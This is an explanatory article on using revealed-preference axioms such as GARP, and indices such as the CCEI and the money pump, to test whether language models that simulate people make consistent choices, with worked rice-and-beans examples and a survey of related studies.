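# Revealed-preference and rationality tests of language models that simulate people

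## Why test a simulated person for consistent choices?

Revealed-preference and rationality tests check whether a set of choices is consistent. Economists developed them for human consumers, and researchers now also apply them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that answer surveys or take part in experiments in place of people. A model in that role is a simulated subject. The tests require only the simulated subject's own choices. If it chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, a researcher can see the inconsistency without any data from people. It is much less clear what the inconsistency implies about how closely the model resembles people, and the value of the tests depends on that.

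### How a language model stands in for people

A language model takes a passage and produces words likely to follow it, so a researcher who wants a person's answer writes a passage that such an answer would naturally complete. In *Using GPT for Market Research*, Israeli, Brand and Ngwe (2023) described a customer with an annual income of $70,000 who was shopping for laptops, listed one laptop with its price, asked whether the customer had bought it, and left the reply blank for an OpenAI model to fill in. Some replies reported a purchase, and others complained that the laptop cost too much. By sending the prompt hundreds of times at prices from $750 to $1,250, the researchers could plot a demand curve, which shows the share of buyers at each price. The customer was close to the simplest kind of simulated person, because the prompt included nothing about who they were apart from their income.

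With a persona, the researcher gives the model a description of a person, such as age, gender and education, and asks how someone like that would respond. With a digital twin, the prompt contains one real individual's past survey responses or interview transcripts, and the model has to predict what that individual would answer next (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset of 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions over three waves, with 88 of the questions held back to test the twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey not designed for that purpose, because firms already hold similarly patchy records on their customers. Their best twins reached 78.8 percent accuracy on questions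 the model had not seen.

Some researchers let many simulated subjects interact in one environment, usually to study what the group does. The survey by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, covers examples ranging from Smallville, a sandbox town where 25 agents keep daily routines and form relationships, to AgentSociety, a simulated city where more than 10,000 agents travel, work and talk. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that such simulations should aim to help explain social patterns and suggest hypotheses, not to copy a real society in detail.

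Market research is the clearest commercial use of simulated people. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The team gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models since superseded, a respondent's demographic profile and a picture of the product. When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the models mostly answered 3, while real people mostly answered 4 or 5. The team then let the models reply in free text and scored each reply by its similarity to reference statements for the five ratings. The correlation between two halves of the human sample is roughly the best that any substitute could achieve, and the correlation between simulated and real average ratings reached about 90 percent of it. Without the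 demographic profiles, Gemini's figure fell from 92 percent to 50, even though the overall spread of its ratings closely resembled the human one.

Social scientists often want to use simulated people for experiments that nobody could run on real people. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) gives the example of Aher and colleagues, who used language models to simulate a study based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In that experiment, an authority figure orders participants to give another person what they believe are painful electric shocks.

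### Checks where no human answers exist

Maier and colleagues could score their simulated consumers because the real surveys already existed, but a firm has the least need for simulated consumers when it already has such surveys. Liang argues more generally that simulated subjects are useful to behavioural science only if they are reliable on problems for which nobody has data. The proposed uses that Hullman and colleagues collect involve such problems, including studying hard-to-reach minorities, giving questionnaires too long for a human to finish, and studying people who lived in the past. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, the management professor John Horton says that businesses have a similar need, because survey response rates have plummeted, answers arrive late, and companies would like to know the effect of a decision before making it.

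A researcher can compare the model with people on old questions and hope that the resemblance carries over to new ones. Liang sees a weakness in that hope. A theory's logic constrains an economist's predictions about new situations, but nothing comparable forces a language model's answers to agree across tasks. Besides being inexpensive, a test of whether they agree is appealing because extrapolation relies on that agreement.

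Axiom tests are also practical to run on models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that they need no labels, known outcomes or human feedback. They do need many choices, which limits their use on human subjects, but a model can answer as many synthetic problems as the researcher generates.

Market researchers also need consistent choices because they often use conjoint analysis to estimate what a product feature is worth. Respondents choose among products that differ in features and price, and a statistical model infers the dollar value of each feature from their choices. The method assumes that the choices come from reasonably stable tastes. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) therefore asks whether a language model's answers to different questions will be "internally consistent in the ways we expect consumers to be". If they are not, the statistical model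 will still produce a dollar value for a feature such as fluoride in toothpaste, but that value won't measure anyone's tastes.

### Preference, utility and axioms

A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will take the tea when both are on offer. Utility is a number attached to each option so that options higher in the ranking get higher numbers. In the basic theory, these numbers only represent the ranking and do not measure pleasure. A person maximizes utility if she picks the available option with the highest number. An axiom is a rule that her choices must obey if they are based on such a ranking. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out four axioms for choices among gambles, two of which apply to choices of any sort. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, even if she judges them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she prefers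 A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

Suppose Anna is planning a Friday evening and prefers the cinema to a concert, a concert to dinner out, and dinner out to the cinema. No utility function can represent these circular preferences, because the cinema's utility would have to be higher than the concert's, the concert's higher than the dinner's, and the dinner's higher than the cinema's. Her preferences could also cost her money. If she holds a dinner voucher and will pay a dollar for each swap she likes, a trader can move her from dinner to concert, from concert to cinema, and from cinema back to dinner, leaving her with the same voucher and three dollars less. All this assumes that nothing relevant changed between her choices. If she went off concerts after a bad one, she would have changed her mind, which doesn't violate transitivity.

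Revealed-preference tests apply the same idea to shopping, where prices and budgets determine what else a person could have bought. The central rule in these tests is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

Axioms of this kind don't specify what a person should prefer. Anna could rank dinner first or last and still satisfy transitivity. *Revealed Rationality* counts this as an advantage, because a researcher can test a model for rationality without deciding which preferences it should have. It is also a limitation when the model is supposed to imitate a particular person, because the model can pass the test with preferences that differ from that person's.

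### The comparison with conservation laws

Researchers who build simulators of the physical world also lack a reference for most of what they simulate, but they can check whether the output is consistent with physical laws. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that generate video from a starting image and a text prompt. They had no real footage of the same scenes, so they measured quantities in the generated videos and checked whether those quantities were related as physics requires.

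One of their 40 tasks shows a ball thrown at 45 degrees. For launch speed v, angle θ and gravity g, with no air resistance, the ball rises to a height H = v² sin²θ / 2g and lands at a distance R = 2v² sinθ cosθ / g. The ratio H/R is therefore tanθ / 4, which is 1/4 at 45 degrees. This ratio doesn't depend on speed or gravity, so the researchers can measure both lengths in pixels. If the ball in the video rises half as far as it travels horizontally, they can tell that the video is wrong without filming a real throw. The best of the eight models scored 57.76 out of 100 across all the tasks. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to simulated vehicle crashes, testing whether they conserve momentum and energy.

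Enforcing a conservation law can even improve a simulator. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) studied models trained only on video of a pendulum. Each model of an undamped pendulum had learned to keep an energy-like quantity roughly constant from one step to the next, but the quantity drifted over longer simulated runs. Pushing it back to its starting value reduced the error in all three undamped models. Advocates of axiom tests would like something similar to hold for simulated people, so that a more consistent subject would also be a more faithful one.

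Breaking a physical law shows that a simulation differs from the real system only if the real system obeys that law. Bao's work includes a case where the real system doesn't. A damped pendulum loses energy to friction, and the same search found no comparable constant quantity in the models of damped pendulums. A simulation of a damped pendulum would therefore be wrong if it conserved energy.

In the investment experiment that *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses as its test data, only 20 of 154 participants satisfied GARP over all 50 of their choices. If real people sometimes make circular choices, then circular choices by a simulated subject do not prove that the simulation is bad, and perfect consistency might be less lifelike. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, faced the same difficulty when they adapted economists' checks on survey answers to language models, so they presented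 the model as an adviser to a household. They reason that a person who fails one of the checks may have limited powers of calculation, whereas an adviser who fails it has made a mistake. This framing does not work for simulating a respondent, because a simulated respondent should share the limits of the real one.

A weaker form of the comparison with physics could still hold. A pendulum with friction is still predictable, so an engineer who knows the damping can check whether a simulation loses energy at the correct rate. Similarly, a researcher who knew how much, and in what ways, people are inconsistent in a given kind of choice could check whether a simulated subject is inconsistent to the same degree. But the researcher would need human data to know this, and the test's main attraction was that it didn't require any.

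### Internal consistency and predictive accuracy

Internal consistency is how well a simulated subject's answers agree with one another, while predictive accuracy is how well they agree with what real people did in the same situation. Measuring predictive accuracy therefore requires data from real people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It builds personas of 6,276 members of the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, from their answers before 2023, then compares the personas' answers with those the same people gave later. Even real answers are an imperfect standard, because people do not always answer the same way twice. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed about 1,000 people, built a simulated twin of each, and found that the twins reproduced survey answers 85 percent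 as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

A simulated person can choose consistently and still be inaccurate. A simulated vegetarian who always orders steak, for example, can satisfy every axiom. The projectile test has a similar gap because gravity cancels out of the ratio, so a video of a ball thrown on the Moon would pass. Alexander and Kling found a real example when they asked six models to vote on taxes for cleaner rivers. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. For example, support fell as the tax rose, and a larger improvement was worth at least as much as a smaller one it contained. Yet the average amounts the two models thought households should pay were about four and six times the human estimates. The models were advising rather than impersonating people, and the comparison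 with the human survey is approximate, but gaps that large are hard to explain by framing alone.

A model can also match a group's average answers without being consistent. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's views on inflation with a survey of the public. The model often came close to the averages for demographic groups, but it matched individual respondents poorly. Some of its answers were so inconsistent that the researchers suspected it had no coherent picture of the concepts. That may be tolerable for a user who wants only group averages.

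Researchers have nonetheless offered agreement with economic theory as a sign of a good simulation; Hullman and colleagues cite six papers that do so. In one of the plainest cases, the laptop study, Israeli and colleagues reported that the model's demand fell as the price rose and that its choices responded to income and to past purchases. These are standard expectations in economics, though not choice axioms. Based on these results and some estimates close to those from human studies, the three researchers called GPT, at a minimum, a "realistic simulator of consumer choice". Further work made them more cautious. In the abstract as revised in April 2026, Brand and colleagues describe the models' estimates of what people would pay as sometimes comparable to human ones but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and they recommend using language models to supplement human studies.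 A wrong sign means that the simulated shoppers would pay extra for a feature that real shoppers would pay to avoid, or the reverse, and this can happen even when the model's demand falls as the price rises.

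## How does a revealed-preference test work?

A revealed-preference test uses a series of shopping trips. On each trip, the researcher sets the prices and the budget, and the subject chooses a bundle, which is a quantity of every good. The budgets have to differ, because a subject who spent the same $10 at the same prices on every trip could choose a new bundle each time without contradiction. All those bundles would cost the same, and the subject might like them equally.

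### Revealed preference and GARP

Suppose a subject has $10 to spend on rice and beans on each of two shopping trips. On the first trip, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and the subject buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans (bundle A). On the second trip, the prices are swapped, and the subject buys 4.5 kilos of rice and 1 of beans (bundle B). The test uses only the cost of each bundle on each trip.

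| | Cost of bundle A | Cost of bundle B |
|---|---|---|
| First trip (rice $1, beans $2) | $10, bought | $6.50 |
| Second trip (rice $2, beans $1) | $8 | $10, bought |

If a subject buys one bundle when another costs no more, the purchase directly reveals that the first ranks at least as high as the second. If the other bundle is strictly cheaper, the first must rank strictly higher, assuming the subject always has a use for a little more of something. Otherwise the subject could have done better by buying the cheaper bundle and spending the change. The subject bought A on the first trip, when B was cheaper, and B on the second, when A was cheaper, so each bundle would have to rank strictly above the other, which is impossible.

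The vector pₜ lists the prices on trip t, and xₜ is the bundle of quantities the subject bought. Trip s's bundle would cost pₜ·xₛ at trip t's prices, which is the sum of each good's price times its quantity. Bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and strictly so if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ.

A contradiction can also involve several trips. Suppose the subject has $2 for drinks, sold in any quantity. On Monday a cup of tea costs $2, coffee $1 and juice $3, and the subject buys one tea. On Tuesday coffee costs $2, juice $1 and tea $3, and the subject buys one coffee. On Wednesday juice costs $2, tea $1 and coffee $3, and the subject buys one juice. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because each day the subject could not afford a cup of one of the other two drinks. But together they imply a ranking of tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea.

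To catch such circles, the researcher adds every comparison that follows from a chain of direct ones, a step called taking the transitive closure. If xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xᵣ, and xᵣ to xₛ, then xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ. GARP requires that whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, through a chain of any length, xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ on the trip when the subject bought xₛ.

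### The weak and strong axioms

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) applies the same rule to pairs of trips only. The drinks purchases satisfy WARP but violate GARP. The strong axiom (SARP) covers chains, as GARP does, but also rules out ties between different bundles. Suppose rice and beans both cost $1 a kilo, and a subject with $10 buys 4 kilos of rice and 6 of beans one day, then 6 of rice and 4 of beans the next. SARP rules this out, but GARP allows it because the subject may be indifferent between the two bundles. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that SARP characterizes a consumer with exactly one best bundle in every budget. Some economists state WARP so that it rules out ties as well.

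Paul Samuelson introduced the weak axiom in 1938, hoping to base the theory of demand on what people buy instead of on unobservable utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea to chains, which gave the strong axiom. Both worked with a complete demand function, which specifies a purchase for every possible budget. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 what can be inferred from a finite list of purchases, and Hal Varian turned that result into a practical test in 1982. Varian also introduced the name GARP. Afriat had called the equivalent condition cyclical consistency, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024).

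Hugh Rose showed in 1958 that WARP and GARP are equivalent when there are only two goods. A picture of a three-trip circle shows why. M is the bundle whose mix of the two goods lies between the mixes of the other two bundles, which are labeled so that X is revealed preferred to Y, Y to M, and M to X. Every bundle on the straight line from X to Y was affordable when the subject bought X.

If M lies below the line, M was strictly cheaper than X on that trip, so X and M contradict each other. If M lies above the line, it contains at least as much of both goods as some point on the line, and more of at least one. M was affordable when the subject bought Y, so that point was cheaper than Y. The point is a blend of X and Y, so X was also cheaper than Y, and X and Y contradict each other. With three goods the argument fails, because M can lie off to one side of the line, as juice does in the drinks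 example.

Budget experiments on language models have mostly used two goods, where every inconsistency involves two answers that directly contradict each other. With three goods, answers can be inconsistent as a set even if no two of them directly contradict each other. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, point out that such choices, which satisfy WARP but violate GARP, could come from someone who can compare any two bundles but prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They analyze data from an earlier experiment with three assets, which makes it possible to separate intransitive comparisons from an inability to compare bundles at all.

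### Afriat's theorem

GARP would be of limited interest if it were just one symptom of rational choice among many. Afriat's theorem establishes that, for a finite list of purchases, it is the whole of it. The following statements are equivalent:

1. Some utility function rationalizes the purchases, and under it the subject can always find a slightly better bundle nearby.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
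3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per trip, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.
4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases. (Concavity implies that a blend of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either.)

The inequalities in the third statement are called the Afriat inequalities. In them, uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar on that trip. The right-hand side is the utility of xₜ, adjusted for how much more or less xₛ would have cost than xₜ on trip t.

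Utility maximization implies GARP. In each direct comparison, the chosen bundle has at least as much utility as the other, and strictly more if the other was strictly cheaper. A chain that violated GARP would therefore give U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … > U(x₁), which is impossible. The argument requires that the subject can always find something slightly better, because a subject who was indifferent to everything could make any choices, including ones that violate GARP.

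The converse is more surprising, since it produces a utility function from the absence of circles alone. Dziewulski and colleagues prove it by construction. They sort the bundles into layers. The top layer contains the bundles with nothing ranked strictly above them, and these get u = 0 and λ = 1. Working downwards, they give each new layer a u low enough to satisfy the inequalities from the layers above, then give each bundle in it a λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities in the other direction. Such a λ always exists, because when the subject bought the lower bundle, any bundle from a higher layer cost strictly more. Bundles in the same layer share a u, and under GARP none of them was strictly cheaper than another when the subject bought that other one, so the inequalities between them hold too.

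With these numbers in hand, the utility of any bundle x is

U(x) = the smallest value, over all trips t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Any bundle the subject could afford on trip t costs no more than xₜ, so the term for trip t is at most uₜ, and so is the bundle's utility. The Afriat inequalities ensure that the utility of xₜ is at least uₜ. Therefore, on every trip, no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one the subject bought.

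For the rice and beans, the inequalities are u_B ≤ u_A − 3.5λ_A and u_A ≤ u_B − 2λ_B. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3.5λ_A − 2λ_B, which no positive λs can satisfy.

*Revealed Rationality* stresses that if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that they fail to maximize utility. The theorem does not explain how the model chose those purchases. Its construction produces one of many utility functions that would fit them, and a model can pass without representing anything like that function.

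### From pass or fail to a score

GARP either holds or fails, and a subject who makes many choices will usually violate it at least once. Researchers therefore measure how far the choices are from satisfying it, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). This index counts a comparison only if the other bundle was cheaper by some margin. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the CCEI is the highest e at which no violation remains.

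In the rice-and-beans example, both budgets are $10. The comparison of A over B is based on a cost of $6.50, so it holds when e is at least 0.65. The comparison of B over A is based on a cost of $8, so it holds when e is at least 0.8. Just below 0.8, only the first comparison holds and there is no contradiction, so the CCEI is 0.8. The contradiction remains at exactly 0.8, so formal definitions use the supremum (the least upper bound of the values of e that pass the test) instead of the maximum.

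The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much money a trader could make from the subject, as a share of the subject's total spending. The trader buys bundle B at the first trip's prices for $6.50 and sells it to the subject on the second trip for $10, making $3.50. They also buy A at the second trip's prices for $8 and sell it to the subject on the first trip for $10, making $2. The total profit is $5.50 and the subject spends $20, so the index is 5.5/20 = 0.275.

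The two comparisons in the circle have margins of 35 percent and 20 percent. Removing the weaker comparison is enough to break the circle, so the CCEI implies a shortfall of only 0.2. The money pump index adds both profits and divides by spending, which with equal budgets gives the average of the two margins, 0.275. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) similarly contrasts the CCEI, which depends on the worst period, with a measure that adds up waste over all periods.

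Three other indices appear in this literature:

- The Houtman-Maks index is the largest number, or share, of trips that satisfy GARP once the researcher discards the rest. Here it is one trip out of two.
- The minimum cost index is the cheapest way to break every circle by deleting comparisons, where each deletion costs the money at stake in it, as a share of total spending. Here it is 2/20 = 0.1.
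- Varian's index lets e differ from trip to trip, so that one bad choice need not lower the standard for all the others.

Calculating the CCEI takes a few lines of code:

1. Fill a table with the cost of every bundle at every trip's prices, pₜ·xₛ.
2. Start with e = 1, and mark the cell for t and s wherever pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. This is the relation matrix.
3. Close the matrix. Take each trip k in turn, and wherever there is a mark from t to k and another from k to s, add one from t to s.
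4. Look for a strict reversal, which is a mark from t to s in the closed matrix together with pₛ·xₜ < e × pₛ·xₛ. If there is none at e = 1, the choices satisfy GARP.
5. Otherwise search for the CCEI by halving. Try e = 0.5, move halfway up after a pass and halfway down after a failure, and repeat steps 2 to 4 each time.

With 25 trips, closing the matrix takes 25³ = 15,625 checks, and halving the search interval twenty times locates the CCEI to within about a millionth. Polisson and Quah say the CCEI is popular mainly because it is easy to calculate. The Houtman-Maks and Varian indices require much more computation.

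The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, which is a known defect. Suppose that on the second trip the subject has only $8 and buys 3.5 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. Bundle A would also have cost exactly $8, so this choice reveals that the subject likes the new bundle at least as much as A. On the first trip, the subject spent $10 on A when the new bundle would have cost $5.50, which reveals a strict preference for A, so GARP fails. But for any e below 1, the second choice no longer reveals a preference for the new bundle over A, so the violation disappears and the CCEI is 1. The money pump index for the same purchases is 4.5/18 = 0.25.

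*Revealed Rationality* shows that experimenters who set the prices can avoid this problem by drawing them at random from a continuous range. The chance of an exact tie is then zero, so a CCEI of 1 does mean that GARP holds. The proof requires that the subject spend the whole budget and that each choice depend only on that trip's prices and income. Experiments on language models often break the second condition because the model can see its earlier answers. Rounding the prices makes ties possible again. A simpler safeguard is to report the result of step 4 at e = 1 alongside the CCEI.

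### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that a CCEI of 0.8 does not show that the subject wasted 20 percent of their income, although many researchers read it that way. Waste implies a goal that the subject could have reached for less money. That goal cannot be utility, since no utility function fits the choices. If the goal is to own the same bundles, the 20 percent figure does not match the possible saving. The rice-and-beans subject could have bought B on the first trip and A on the second for $14.50 instead of $20, a saving of 27.5 percent. In Echenique's own two-trip example, the CCEI is also 0.8, but the saving is 35 percent.

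Polisson and Quah defend a narrower reading. Suppose the subject has a well-behaved utility function. If it ranks A at least as high as B, the subject overspent on the second trip, because $8 would have bought something at least as good. If it ranks B at least as high as A, the subject overspent on the first trip, because $6.50 would have been enough. Whatever the function is, the subject could have done as well for about 20 percent less on at least one trip, and under the function most favorable to the subject, the possible saving on any trip is not materially larger. Echenique accepts this as the closest link between the index and wasted money, and recommends that researchers adopt the wording. The narrower reading seems right to me in substance, but it describes only the subject's worst trip, so it doesn't mean the subject wasted a fifth of all income.

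Echenique's second criticism, which bears more directly on simulated subjects, is that the CCEI can give the same score to subjects who are inconsistent at very different rates. Two shoppers, Alice and Bob, might each switch between the same two sets of tastes over ten trips. Alice uses one set on nine trips and the other once, while Bob alternates. Alice is steadier, yet with the prices in Echenique's example both have a CCEI of 0.8, because one clash between the two sets of tastes is enough to determine the score. A language model that slips once in ten answers could likewise score the same as one that changes character at every other question. The Houtman-Maks index does distinguish Alice from Bob, because removing one trip makes Alice's choices consistent, while Bob's require removing five.

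There is also no natural threshold for a good score. Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons", and admitted that the number had no real basis. Scores depend on the budgets too, so a comparison between a model and people is fair only if both faced similar ones. The budgets also affect the test's power, which is its ability to detect an inconsistent subject.

### Giving the test to a simulated subject

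Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later experiments in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In their first message, they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a human decision maker and to give an answer in each of 25 rounds. In a second message, they explained the task. In one version, the model had to divide 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay, with a 50 percent chance for each. They asked three questions to check that the model had understood, then presented the budgets. For each budget, they gave the number of dollars a point would return in asset A and in asset B, and asked for an allocation. In other versions, the two goods were money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

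The returns set the prices. If a point in asset A returns $1 and a point in asset B returns 50 cents, it takes one point to get a dollar from A and two to get a dollar from B. A model that answers "20 and 80" buys $20 from A and $40 from B. If the returns then swap and it answers "90 and 10", it buys $45 from A and $10 from B. These amounts are ten times the rice-and-beans purchases, so the two answers violate GARP with a CCEI of 0.8.

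The researcher must also decide how many of its own earlier answers the model can see. In the main condition of *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), each budget arrived as a new turn in one conversation, with all previous turns visible. Another condition put all 25 budgets in a single prompt, which lowered the average CCEI on the risk task from 0.980 to 0.739 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researcher can also open a fresh conversation for every budget. The model then cannot keep its answers consistent by looking back at them, so a high score would have to come from the prompt and the model's own tendencies. In all these setups, *Revealed Rationality* advises keeping one role for the whole batch of budgets, since two different people have no reason to rank the options the same way.

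The answer format also matters, because a subject who maximizes utility can violate GARP when choosing from a menu instead of allocating freely. Chen and colleagues offered a menu of 11 options in one condition, and Wang and colleagues offered one of 21. An example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues shows the problem with goods sold only in whole units. A shopper with $3 buys an apple for $3 when pears cost $2, and later buys a pear for $3 when apples cost $2. These purchases violate GARP, but neither was a mistake if the shopper likes the two fruits equally and has no use for the spare dollar. The violation shows a mistake only if the spare dollar could have bought something the shopper wanted. Free allocation of 100 points is much closer to the continuous budgets that the theorem assumes.

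Some replies contain no usable choice. Wang and colleagues discarded three kinds: refusals, replies in the wrong format, and allocations that broke the rules, such as points that did not add up to 100. They kept asking until they had 25 valid answers. Chen and colleagues also left out invalid replies. These made up 4.7 percent of the total when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was 0.5, and 9.8 percent when it was 1.

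Discarding invalid replies can raise the score but never lower it, because removing a trip cannot create a violation. Asking again restores the length of the list, but if the model tends to fail on the budgets that are hardest for it, the score describes its behavior only on the attempts that succeeded. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of invalid answers as a measure of the model's performance, and found that only four of the 12 published experiments they reviewed had done so.

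## What does passing the test rule out?

A pass is informative only if a subject without stable preferences would probably have failed. Some budgets make failure impossible. If one budget line lies entirely above another, the subject could not have afforded any purchase on the higher line with the lower budget, so no pair of choices can violate GARP. Even when the lines cross, most pairs of choices may satisfy GARP. In the rice-and-beans example, the two purchases contradict each other only if the shopper spends less than a third of the money on the cheaper good on both trips. A shopper who divided the $10 at random on each trip would pass eight times in nine.

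### Random choice as a benchmark

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned this reasoning into a standard check. It builds on the economist Gary Becker's suggestion that shoppers might pick a random point on the budget line. The check simulates many such shoppers with the experiment's budgets, and the test's power is the share who violate GARP. Power tends to rise with the number of budgets, because every pair of trips is another chance for a contradiction, and 25 trips contain 300 pairs.

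*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) compared random choosers with real people in two earlier experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner. In the other, they chose among gambles in which a better chance of winning meant a smaller prize.

| | Sharing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choosers who violated GARP | 75% | 91% |
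| People who violated GARP | 9% | 44% |
| Average CCEI of random choosers | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Average CCEI of people | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Random choice on the sharing budgets achieves an average CCEI of 0.88, so a simulated subject with that score is no more consistent than the average random chooser. A reader therefore needs to know the random score for the same budgets to interpret a CCEI. Chen and colleagues ran a check of this kind in their GPT experiment.

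Measuring power with uniform random choice can still be misleading, because real choices tend to cluster. If the budget lines cross far from the points people choose, many random choosers may fail the test, but most human inconsistencies would go undetected. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build artificial subjects by drawing, for each budget, one of the choices people made there. They then count how often these subjects violate GARP. In one of their examples, with two people and two budgets, 25 percent of the artificial subjects would violate GARP. In another, with the same budgets but different choices, none would. Uniform random choice gives a violation rate of about 12 percent in both cases.

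The same shuffling could be useful for simulated subjects. Suppose a researcher gives a language model 500 personas, then randomly reassigns the answers on each budget among them. If the shuffled subjects pass as often as the original ones, the passes are no evidence that each persona has its own preferences, because the model may be giving nearly the same answers for all of them.

### Area and predictive success

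The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a related measure in 1991. He treated a theory as a claim that the outcome will fall within a certain set, and defined the theory's area as that set's share of all possible outcomes. The smaller the area, the more demanding the theory. For GARP, the area is the share of all possible lists of purchases that satisfy it, which equals one minus the test's power against uniform random choice. In the rice-and-beans example, the area is 8/9.

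Selten then defined predictive success as the pass rate minus the area. In the sharing experiment, 91 percent of people and 25 percent of random choosers passed, so predictive success was 0.66. In the gambling experiment it was 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47. A theory that allows everything has a pass rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied the measure to household purchases to distinguish a real success for economic theory from a pass on a test so weak that "almost anything goes".

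Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) give an extreme example of such weakness in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*. They analyzed choices among five knitted ponchos by 336 members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. For 167 of them, no strict ranking of the ponchos could explain every choice. The theory that people have a ranking but overlook some options could explain all 167. However, it could also explain all 10,000 sets of randomly generated choices, so its predictive success was zero. Another theory of limited attention, which assumes that people still notice an option when the menu gets shorter, fitted only 62 percent of the 167 but just 21 percent of the random choosers, so its predictive success was 0.41.

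Dividing the pass rate by the area, instead of subtracting the area from it, would favor very narrow theories, and the highest-scoring theory would predict only the single most likely outcome. Selten rejected the ratio for this reason, according to *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026). Cueva also objects that predictive success treats all failures alike, whether the subject narrowly failed or was very inconsistent. Comparing the full range of CCEI scores among subjects with the range among random choosers avoids that problem.

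The name "predictive success" is misleading for simulations. A score of 0.9 means that the simulated subjects' choices satisfy GARP far more often than expected by chance. The calculation includes no human choices, so it cannot show that the simulated subjects predict what people choose.

### More products make the test easier to pass

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that the test becomes much less demanding as the number of goods grows. Their first illustration has two budgets and two goods. Some choices on each budget line are risky, and a shopper who makes a risky choice on both lines violates GARP. The area, meaning the share of possible choice pairs that satisfy GARP, is 40/49 (about 0.82), so a shopper who chooses at random fails about 18 percent of the time. When they add a third good, the area rises to about 0.95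 and the failure rate falls to about 5 percent.

Their main theorem covers any number of goods. If the number of shopping trips stays fixed while the number of goods K grows, the area satisfies

area ≥ 1 − C·e^(−cK),

where C depends on the number of trips and c is a positive number that depends on how prices vary. The second term shrinks exponentially, so almost every possible list of purchases ends up satisfying GARP.

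To see why, suppose the shop in the rice-and-beans example sells 20 goods instead of two. On the second trip, ten of them cost twice as much as before and the other ten cost half as much. The first purchase would be cheaper on the second trip only if the shopper had spent less than a third of the money on the goods that doubled in price. With one good in each group, a random division of the money meets that condition a third of the time. With ten in each group, the money is spread over many goods, so each group's share is usually close to half. The share spent on the goods that doubled in price falls below a third only about 6 percent of the time. A contradiction also requires a similarly lopsided purchase on the second trip, so its probability drops from one in nine to about one in 240. Crawford and Tian compare this to flipping many coins, where most results are near half heads because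 many more sequences produce them.

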